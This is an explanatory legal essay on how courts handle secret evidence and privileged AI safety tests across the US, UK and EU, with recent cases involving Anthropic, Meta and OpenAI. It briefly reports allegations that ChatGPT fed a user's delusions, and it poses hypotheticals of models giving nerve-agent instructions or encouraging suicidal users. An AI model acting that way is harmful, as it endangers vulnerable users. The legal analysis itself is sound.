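In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading case on the *state secrets privilege*. The privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when its release would harm national security.

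Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so a developer that wants to keep its own tests secret needs another legal ground. The head of the department concerned must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter. The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The judge examines the claim more closely when the other side has a greater need for the evidence, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court thought the widows had less need for the report because they could have questioned the surviving crew instead, and it upheld the claim although no judge had read the report.

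The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead men found a copy through the internet in 2000. It attributed the crash to an engine fire and showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required. It did not describe the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in *Herring v. United States* (2005), reasoning that the government might have meant to protect details of the bomber itself. That reading is generous to the government, because the report looks much more embarrassing than dangerous. A judge who read it in 1950 could have seen this.

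If the government's secrecy claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence. The plaintiff can continue with its other evidence. If that isn't enough, or if the government can't defend itself without the secret evidence, the judge may dismiss the case without deciding whether the government broke the law.

The Supreme Court strengthened the state secrets privilege twice in one week in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his detention in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there, but the Supreme Court let the government block the testimony because it would amount to official confirmation. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men who accused the FBI of spying on them because of their religion argued that a surveillance statute letting judges examine secret material in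 private had replaced the privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, noting that the statute never mentions the privilege. If Congress wanted AI developers to be able to contest a secret test in court, it would be wise to name the privilege in the statute.

### Evidence for the judge alone

The privilege suits a government that wants to keep evidence out of the case. But a government that has restricted a company for secret reasons usually wants the judge to read those reasons without the company seeing them. Several American laws allow the judge to read the classified part of the record privately and *ex parte* (without the other side), and to rely on it.

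The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is the law behind one of the AI cases below. Under the text published by GovInfo, the company gets the unclassified record, except for privileged or otherwise protected material, and only the court gets the classified information. Later clauses, reproduced by FindLaw, bar the court from ever releasing the sealed part to the company or the public, and require it to return the whole record to the government when the case ends. Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* lets the government submit the classified basis for an export decision to the judge ex parte.

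The Constitution sets a low minimum for what the government must disclose. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it before losing its property, but had no right to the classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, went a bit further in *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012). It expected the government to lessen the effect of secret evidence where it could, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the original.

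### Criminal trials

A prosecutor can't use secrecy this way. In the 1970s, defendants who knew secrets sometimes threatened to reveal them at trial unless the government dropped the charges, a tactic called "graymail". Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA), which makes both sides settle most questions about secret evidence before trial.

The defendant must give notice of any classified information he expects to reveal. The judge holds a hearing, closed if the Attorney General asks, and decides what is relevant and admissible. The government can then offer to substitute a copy with passages removed, a summary, or a statement admitting the facts that the secret document would tend to prove. If a defendant wants the code of a secret tracking tool to show that it sometimes picks out the wrong person, prosecutors might instead admit that it does so once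 in every 20 uses. At trial, the judge should accept a substitute only if it leaves the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make his defence.

If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge will then normally dismiss the charges, but can impose something milder, such as striking out a witness's testimony. In a civil case under *Reynolds*, withholding the evidence instead hurts the case of the person suing the government.

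*United States v. Michaud* is an example involving a technical method. In early 2015 the FBI seized a website for sharing child abuse images and kept it running for about two weeks. Visitors used Tor, software that hides a user's internet address. The FBI exploited a flaw in the Tor browser to make visitors' computers reveal their addresses, and one address led to Jay Michaud in Washington state. His lawyers asked for the FBI's complete code, including the exploit, to check whether it had done more than the warrant allowed and whether it could have let somebody else plant files on his computer.

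Judge Robert Bryan first ordered the FBI to hand over the code. After a private session with the government in May 2016, he accepted that the government had good reasons to withhold the exploit and that the defence had good reasons to see it. He let the FBI keep the code but excluded the evidence obtained with it. In March 2017 prosecutors dropped the case, telling the court that disclosure was "not currently an option". Some other judges in cases from the same operation ruled that defendants did not need the exploit, so a defendant's access depended a good deal on the judge.

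Mozilla, whose Firefox browser shares code with Tor's, had asked for details of the flaw so it could fix it, but Judge Bryan denied the request. An AI developer would be in the same position if government testers found a way around its safeguards and kept the method for their own use.

### Special advocates in Britain

British judges can also exclude secret evidence under a doctrine called public interest immunity, after weighing the harm of disclosure against the needs of justice. The Justice and Security Act 2013 added a way to keep the evidence in the case. If disclosure would damage national security, a judge in one of the higher civil courts can allow a *closed material procedure*. In this procedure, the government shows its secret evidence to the judge in a hearing that the other party, its lawyers and the public can't attend.

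A *special advocate*, a barrister with a security clearance, attends on behalf of the excluded party. She can argue that more of the material should be open, question the government's witnesses and attack its evidence. She can talk freely to the party until she reads the closed material. After that, she needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party, and the government can object. The judge then writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one.

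How much the excluded party must be told depends on what it stands to lose. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords ruled that a terrorism suspect living under severe restrictions must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court did not extend this requirement to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. The position of a company that has lost export sales seems closer to the officer's than to the suspect's.

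In 2011, when the government proposed extending the procedure to ordinary civil cases, most practising special advocates opposed it as inherently unfair. They complained, among other things, that they had no practical way to call their own evidence. That would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI test, since a barrister is unlikely to spot a faulty scoring script without help.

### The essence of the case in the European Union

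The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, requires governments to disclose a minimum even when they plead national security. ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality, had lived in Britain for 15 years when officials refused to let him back in on security grounds. A British tribunal upheld the refusal, giving most of its reasons in a closed judgment. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that such a person must at least learn the essence of the grounds against him, even if some of the evidence stays secret. If the authorities withhold something that the national court thinks they could safely disclose, the court must decide the case without it. Britain has since left the EU, but the rule still applies in member states when they act under EU law.

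Six weeks later the Court decided *Kadi II*. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as linked to al-Qaeda. The Court held that he was entitled to be told the reasons and to answer them, and that EU judges must check that evidence supports at least one sufficiently detailed reason. The authorities may withhold evidence, but the judges will then rely only on the material they have. In Kadi's case that material didn't support any of the allegations, and the Court upheld the annulment of the freeze. It applied similar reasoning to an Iranian company, Fulmen, later that year, so the protection also covers companies.

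| Procedure | The judge gets | The excluded party gets | The public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state secrets privilege | A sworn claim, sometimes the evidence | No secret evidence, and perhaps no trial | The ruling, without the secrets |
| US civil review of a classified record | The whole record | The unclassified part, sometimes a summary | Open filings and the open ruling |
| US criminal trial under CIPA | The evidence and the proposed substitute | A substitute; cleared lawyers may see more | The substitute, if either side uses it at trial |
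| UK closed material procedure | The whole case, tested by a special advocate | The open evidence, sometimes a gist | The open judgment |
| EU rule in *ZZ* and *Kadi II* | Whatever the authorities will produce | At least the essence of the grounds | A judgment without the confidential parts |

### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic refused to let the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced online that the government was cutting ties with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

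Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote three days after the online announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic received the papers behind the formal designation only after it had sued.

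Anthropic's staff explained in sworn statements that they could not do this. A deployed model doesn't change, the company has no access to it, and the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and dropped the argument. It relied instead on the fear that a future model might contain hidden faults, but it never discussed in its record why the department's own testing would miss them.

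Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and, citing *Ralls*, that it had denied the company due process. She wrote that the designation rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected if anyone had asked.

In Washington, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as saying that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have had judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The government had by then dropped the claim about altering deployed models in this case too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's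 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates.

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case requires a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The Washington majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The courts also disagreed about due process. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the process sufficient because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company contest them. Judge Karen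 LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats like foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

Secret evidence seems to have played little or no part in the litigation. The 2018 law would have let the government show the D.C. Circuit classified material that Anthropic could never see, but none of the docket entries listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse up to 26 August is marked sealed or classified. Anthropic filed its 422-page appendix in four open volumes. The two courts disagreed mainly about the law and how far to trust the government. The litigation therefore gives little guidance on how judges would treat a classified test. It does show that officials can be wrong about a model in ways its developer can see immediately, and that correcting them may not win the case.

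On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The California and Washington judgments both stand, but contractors must still obey the surviving designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### The export-control directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed permission to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or to offer them to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day. The company said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*).

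The legal basis was odd too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive, though Anthropic itself did not. The Californian company makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington to set the directive aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's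 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

No judge decided whether Legion was right. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Legion then dropped the suit, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm. The government normally has 60 days to answer a civil complaint, more than three times as long as the directive lasted. It could therefore impose the restriction, negotiate with the company and lift the controls before it had to show anybody its evidence.

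If the case had continued, Legion would have been in a weak position. The export-control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The department could have given the judge its classified reasons in private. Legion was only a customer, so it had no inside knowledge of the models to help it guess what the government had found.

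### One disputed cyber test in three legal systems

Suppose a government team runs a new model 100 times against a copy of an electricity company's network. The model breaks in 31 times. The classified threshold is 25 per cent, so the government bars the developer from selling the model abroad. The developer doesn't know that the testers accidentally left a working password in the network in 12 of the runs, and that the model succeeded in all 12. In the other 88 runs, it broke in 19 times, or about 22 per cent, which is below the threshold.

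In the United States, the developer could claim that it had been denied due process. Under *Ralls* it would get the unclassified record, perhaps just a letter mentioning "significant cyber capability". The judge could read the test logs in private, but she would have nobody to ask why 12 runs went so much better than the rest, and she would probably defer to the testers. A court following *Al Haramain* might press for a summary or for access by a cleared lawyer. Clearance needn't be an obstacle, since some developers have held it. Anthropic, for example, had a Top Secret facility clearance before its dispute with the defence department. But the executive branch decides who needs to know a secret, and judges seldom overrule it.

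If the developer sued for damages instead and demanded the logs, the government could claim the state secrets privilege. If the court upheld the claim, the logs would be excluded and the developer would have no way to prove the mistake. The developer would do better under the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), but that law applies only to criminal cases. It would have to sell the model abroad anyway and be charged, and few companies would risk a conviction. If the judge in that case agreed that the quality of the test mattered to the defence, prosecutors could admit that 12 runs contained a password without revealing anything else about the network.

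In Britain, the developer would ask the High Court to review the decision, and the minister would apply for a closed material procedure. The developer's engineers could brief the special advocate before she read the logs, but she couldn't easily ask them questions afterwards. They should give her a checklist covering leftover passwords, human help, repeated attempts and changes to the scoring. With it, she might well find the 12 runs she could otherwise miss, and an important mistake of fact can be enough to overturn a decision. If she won, the developer might learn that the test was faulty but not how.

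In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a model, and the developer could challenge that decision in the General Court in Luxembourg. The developer would have to be told the essence of the case, for example that the model broke into a simulated electricity network in more than a quarter of attempts without human help. That wouldn't reveal the password. Because the developer has the model, it could build a similar network, run its own test and show the court a lower score, and the Commission would have to explain the gap. If the Commission refused to produce the logs, the judges might find that the Commission had too little evidence, as in *Kadi II*. The developer would have less protection if a member state imposed the restriction purely on national security grounds, because the AI Act doesn't cover those and the EU standard might not apply.

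Courts in all three systems can also appoint their own expert. A specialist with a security clearance, asked only whether the 100 runs were valid, could probably find the password without telling the developer anything about the network. Judges rarely appoint experts in national security cases, and the government would still decide whether to grant the clearance.

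## Can a company keep its own safety tests out of court?

Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so a developer facing a lawsuit will usually rely on attorney-client privilege or work-product protection to keep its internal safety tests from the other side. Either can block disclosure completely, while a trade secret claim seldom does.

*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Suppose a model gives a tester instructions for making a nerve agent, and an engineer emails the company's lawyer for advice. The company can withhold the email, but if the other side's lawyer questions the engineer under oath, the engineer has to say what the model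 did.

*Work-product protection* covers documents that a party, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent may still obtain the facts in such a document if it badly needs them and can't get them elsewhere, for example because the developer has deleted the model version that the document describes. The lawyers' own opinions almost always stay protected.

For both protections, the party withholding a document has to prove that the document qualifies, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021). Most disputes are about whether the company made the document to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, or would have made it anyway to run its business.

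### Reports on data breaches

A company that suffers a data breach has to find out how the attackers got in, whether or not anyone sues. Its lawyers often hire the investigators, hoping to keep the report private.

The bank Capital One had paid the security company Mandiant since November 2015 to be ready for cybersecurity incidents, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). After a breach in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant, but it described the same work as the 2015 contract. The bank paid Mandiant from a business budget and sent the resulting report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Customers who sued over the breach asked for the report. To withhold it, the bank had to show that Mandiant would not have written much the same report without the prospect of litigation.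 A magistrate judge ruled in May 2020 that the bank had not shown this, and a district judge agreed in June.

The law firm Clark Hill lost its case in 2021. Hackers had published papers about its client Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, who sued the firm. Clark Hill claimed that its usual security company, eSentire, had investigated for business reasons, while a second company, Duff & Phelps, had investigated for the lawyers. The judge read the Duff & Phelps report privately and concluded that there was only one real investigation, because the firm had brought in Duff & Phelps "instead of" eSentire, as JD Supra quotes the ruling. According to Wilson Sonsini, members of the firm's leadership and IT team had received the report, and so had the FBI. The judge also rejected attorney-client privilege, because the firm had mainly wanted security advice, not help for its lawyers in giving legal advice.

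The retailer Target had more success in 2015, two years after thieves stole millions of its customers' card details. One team from Verizon investigated for the payment-card companies and another for Target's lawyers, and the two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' inquiry, according to *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach* (2015). Banks suing Target argued that it would have had to investigate anyway to keep its customers and prevent another breach, according to Hunton's *Federal Court Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine Upheld*. The judge mostly sided with Target, partly because the banks could learn from other material how the breach had happened. But he made Target hand over its chief executive's updates to the board, which contained no legal advice.

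### Red-teaming through a law firm

Having its law firm hire the *red team*, people who attack a model to find its faults, would probably do little to help a developer keep pre-release tests out of court. The developer needs those tests to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add, and it would need them even if nobody ever sued. If a statute requires a test, the developer will find it even harder to present that test as the lawyers' project.

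Suppose a developer pays a testing company every year to check whether its models help with biological weapons. This year its lawyers sign the contract and stamp the report "privileged", but the test is the same and the engineers still use the results. This arrangement resembles the one in Capital One. Now suppose a user's family sues, and the lawyers hire a separate team to recreate the user's conversations and help prepare a defence. The safety staff run their own investigation, and only the lawyers read the separate team's report. The lawyers could probably withhold that report, because the facts are similar to those in Target.

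A company can withhold a report most easily when the report is least useful for safety, because circulating it more widely weakens the company's claim to withhold it. If the lawyers' team finds a fault that the safety staff missed, the engineers need to know about it. The company can tell them about the fault without giving them the lawyers' analysis, but the family could then ask what the engineers learned and what they changed.

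### When lawyers edit research

Between November 2022 and July 2023, researchers at Meta exchanged messages about advice from the company's lawyers on its studies of teenagers. Meta was already facing federal lawsuits over social media's effects on young people. It later handed over four documents containing these messages in a separate consumer-protection suit by the District of Columbia, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged.

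The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes advice to remove passages about what Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerability, and efforts to block or redesign a study. Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately. She held that an executive's public denial that Meta buried inconvenient research did not waive the privilege, because he had revealed no legal advice.

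In October 2025 Williams nevertheless ordered Meta to hand the documents over under the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime, fraud or, under District law, some other serious misconduct. She found probable cause that Meta had followed advice to obscure its liability, but expressly did not decide whether it had. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

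Two California courts then refused to apply the exception to the same documents. The federal court found no destruction of evidence because Meta still had the drafts from before the lawyers' advice (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It ordered Meta to produce those drafts, so the plaintiffs could see what had changed without reading the advice.

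The state court in Los Angeles held that the privilege covers advice on how to direct research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes this ruling in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, and argues that Williams's reasoning would expose ordinary advice on reducing legal risk. The objection has some merit, because Williams did not find that anyone had destroyed evidence. The federal court's solution gives plaintiffs most of what they need, but only if the company has kept its old drafts.

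In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's order. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The decision is therefore much weaker support for her conclusion than a ruling that she was right.

AI developers may worry more about a remark by another judge, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In August, she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and therefore not privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She was considering whether Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, could testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She would still decide message by message, and she found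 that one exhibit was pure legal opinion and protected. She also noted that California's state courts apply a different standard.

In her view, nobody has to show misconduct. She would probably let the other side see an instruction from a company lawyer telling a safety team to delete the sentence "this model would help a beginner" from a draft evaluation. Even if she found the instruction privileged, a witness could describe what the original draft said.

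### Showing the report to somebody else

A company that voluntarily shows a privileged communication to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. A developer that gives its lawyers' analysis of a failed test to a regulator should expect plaintiffs to ask for it too. In 1978 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, let a company keep its privilege after sharing material with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nearly every other federal appeals court has rejected this rule, known as *selective waiver*. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected it even though prosecutors had promised to keep the documents confidential.

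Work-product protection survives more sharing than attorney-client privilege does. A company loses it by giving the document to an opponent, or to someone likely to pass it on to an opponent. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical could show its independent auditor a document about expected litigation without losing protection. But in a 1997 case, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost both protections by giving documents to the defence department's contract auditors, because those auditors might have become its opponents in a dispute. An AI developer would therefore risk less by showing a litigation memo to a private auditor bound to confidentiality than to an agency that could penalise it.

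Since 2006, a statute has let banks give privileged material to their regulators during supervision without losing the privilege against everyone else. Congress has not passed an equivalent for AI developers. Such a law would encourage them to share legal analysis with government testers, but it would not make ordinary test reports privileged. Capital One could not have used the bank statute to protect the Mandiant report, because the report had no protection to begin with.

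Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits the damage from waiver in other ways. If a developer deliberately gives a federal agency one privileged document, it has to disclose related ones only when fairness requires it. A federal judge can also order that disclosure during a lawsuit won't waive privilege in that case or any other. Such orders mostly let companies take back documents they produced by mistake. In a 2022 antitrust case, Meta reclaimed nine emails or parts of emails, and the judge found it had kept privilege over all but one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Privilege Was Not Waived* (2022). But only a judge in a pending lawsuit can issue such an order, so a developer couldn't get one before sharing a report with METR in the ordinary course of business.

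### Should audits have their own privilege?

Under these rules, a cautious developer has a reason not to commission a harsh audit. If the auditor finds that a model helps people make weapons, the report may become a plaintiff's strongest evidence, while a company that never commissioned an audit would have no report to hand over. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by making audit reports privileged, even when the company shares them with a regulator. The Supreme Court warned in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all," so the rule would have to be clear.

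Legislatures have let organisations in other fields keep some internal audits and error reports out of court. Oregon created a privilege for companies' environmental audits in 1993, and other states followed. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals report medical errors to registered safety organisations without giving those reports to people who sue them, though patients' original medical records stay available. Courts have been less willing to create such protections themselves. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield an accounting firm's audit papers from the tax authority, reasoning that an independent auditor owes a duty to the public as well as to its client.

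One objection to an audit privilege is that it would hide known dangers. Suppose an auditor warns a company in January that its chatbot encourages suicidal users. The company does nothing, and a user dies by suicide in June. The audit report is the family's best proof that the company knew, but the privilege would keep it from them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the states' audit privileges because it thought they encouraged secrecy. Instead, it offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations.

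A narrower privilege would answer much of this objection. Oregon's law removes the protection if a company doesn't promptly start fixing a violation. An AI version could protect the auditor's opinions and recommendations for 90 days, but never the scores, test logs or model versions. The company in the example would have lost its protection by May. Developers may also need less encouragement to test than supporters of a privilege think, because customers, insurers and some laws already push them to do it.

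### Trade secrets

American courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets. If the other side needs the material, a judge can require the company to disclose it under a protective order. These orders often allow only outside lawyers and approved experts to read source code, on a computer with no internet connection.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court had to decide how much a murder defendant could see of the software used against him. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes. The expert would have to accept $1 million in liability if the company's secrets got out. The company also said that at ten lines an hour, reading all 170,000 lines would take eight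 and a half years.

The New Jersey court ordered that Corey Pickett's lawyers and experts be given access to the source code and related documents, under a protective order that would keep the code from the public. It left the terms to the trial judge. The court held that Pickett needed an independent review to challenge the program's reliability before trial. An expert who examined New York City's own DNA software under an earlier court order had found that it dropped some data without notifying users. An error in the code that scores an AI test could go unnoticed in the same way. But a defendant facing prison has a stronger claim to see the code than a company suing over lost sales.

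In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the European Court of Justice gave judges and regulators a larger role in deciding trade secrecy claims. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy.

The Court ruled that EU data protection law entitles people in CK's position to an understandable explanation, not just a formula, of how the system used their data. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore learn which facts changed the result without seeing the algorithm, and the public sees neither. The judgment applies only to automated decisions about an individual,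 so nobody can use it to demand a developer's general safety tests.

Protective orders work better for commercial secrets than for dangerous ones. If an expert leaks source code, the owner can sue for its losses, but no payment could undo the leak of an answer key for a test about weapons. A judge might let the experts see the scores and the scoring code but not the answers, or let one vetted expert check the answers.

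### What AI companies have had to hand over

OpenAI has already had to disclose a lot in the copyright suits against it in New York. It tried to limit disclosure of ChatGPT conversations, mainly on grounds of relevance and users' privacy. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million of them, relying on the removal of personal details and an existing protective order (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). By March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and the journal of its co-founder Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

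OpenAI had more success in protecting its lawyers' messages. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its reasons for deleting two collections of pirated books, partly because it claimed to have acted in good faith. Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit* quotes her reasoning. Stein overturned her order in February 2026 because OpenAI had not disclosed any privileged material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026). A developer could rely on this ruling to keep its lawyers' files private while denying that it knowingly released a dangerous model. It would be much more likely to lose that protection if it told a jury that its lawyers had approved the release.

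Lawsuits over harm from chatbots may test the protection of safety records more directly. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and that OpenAI put profit before users' safety. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a similar one in state court, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

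New Mexico obtained internal warnings by Meta's safety staff about AI companions and filed them in court. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg let minors use the companions despite those warnings, Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports. No widely reported ruling has yet settled whether an AI developer's red-team report is privileged, so the decisions on Meta's research are the closest guide.

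A December 2026 ruling dealt with dangerous details in a developer's records. In February of that year, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the user's first account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits allege that two employees who reviewed the account had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replies that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

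OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation among other reasons. She refused on 3 December, noting that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the press had already reported many of the conversations. But she granted the plaintiffs' request to black out "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A judge could treat a red-team transcript the same way, removing the instructions but still showing that the model gave them.

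## What must developers show regulators, and what may they black out?

A regulator can ask for a developer's safety records before anything has gone wrong if a statute allows it, whereas a plaintiff gets them only afterwards and with a judge's approval. By December 2026, two such statutes applied to the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European regulator can demand the full text of a company's safety documents, while the American states mostly read the same redacted copy as the public.

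### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that offers such a model in the EU must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also keep technical documentation of its evaluations, including the metrics and results, and of any adversarial testing.

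Article 91 lets the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, request this documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the trade site PPC Land. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027.

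The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, up to the highest level that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that it can't record the test questions, whereas UK AISI needs the company to agree to this voluntarily.

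The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must first consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't bar those who have, which is useful because many of the best evaluators work for developers.

Article 78 requires officials and their experts to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, the purpose of investigations, and public and national security. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties all fall on the officials, so a company can't cite Article 78 to withhold a test result from the AI Office.

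### The code of practice

Most large developers meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up for the EU in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a *framework*, which explains how it assesses and manages risk across all its models, and a *model report* for each new model. It sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. It sends the model report by the time the model goes on the market, also unredacted unless a national security law that binds the company requires otherwise. That exception could matter a lot for American developers. If the NSA gave OpenAI a classified score under Executive Order 14409, OpenAI would have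 to leave it out of the AI Office's copy.

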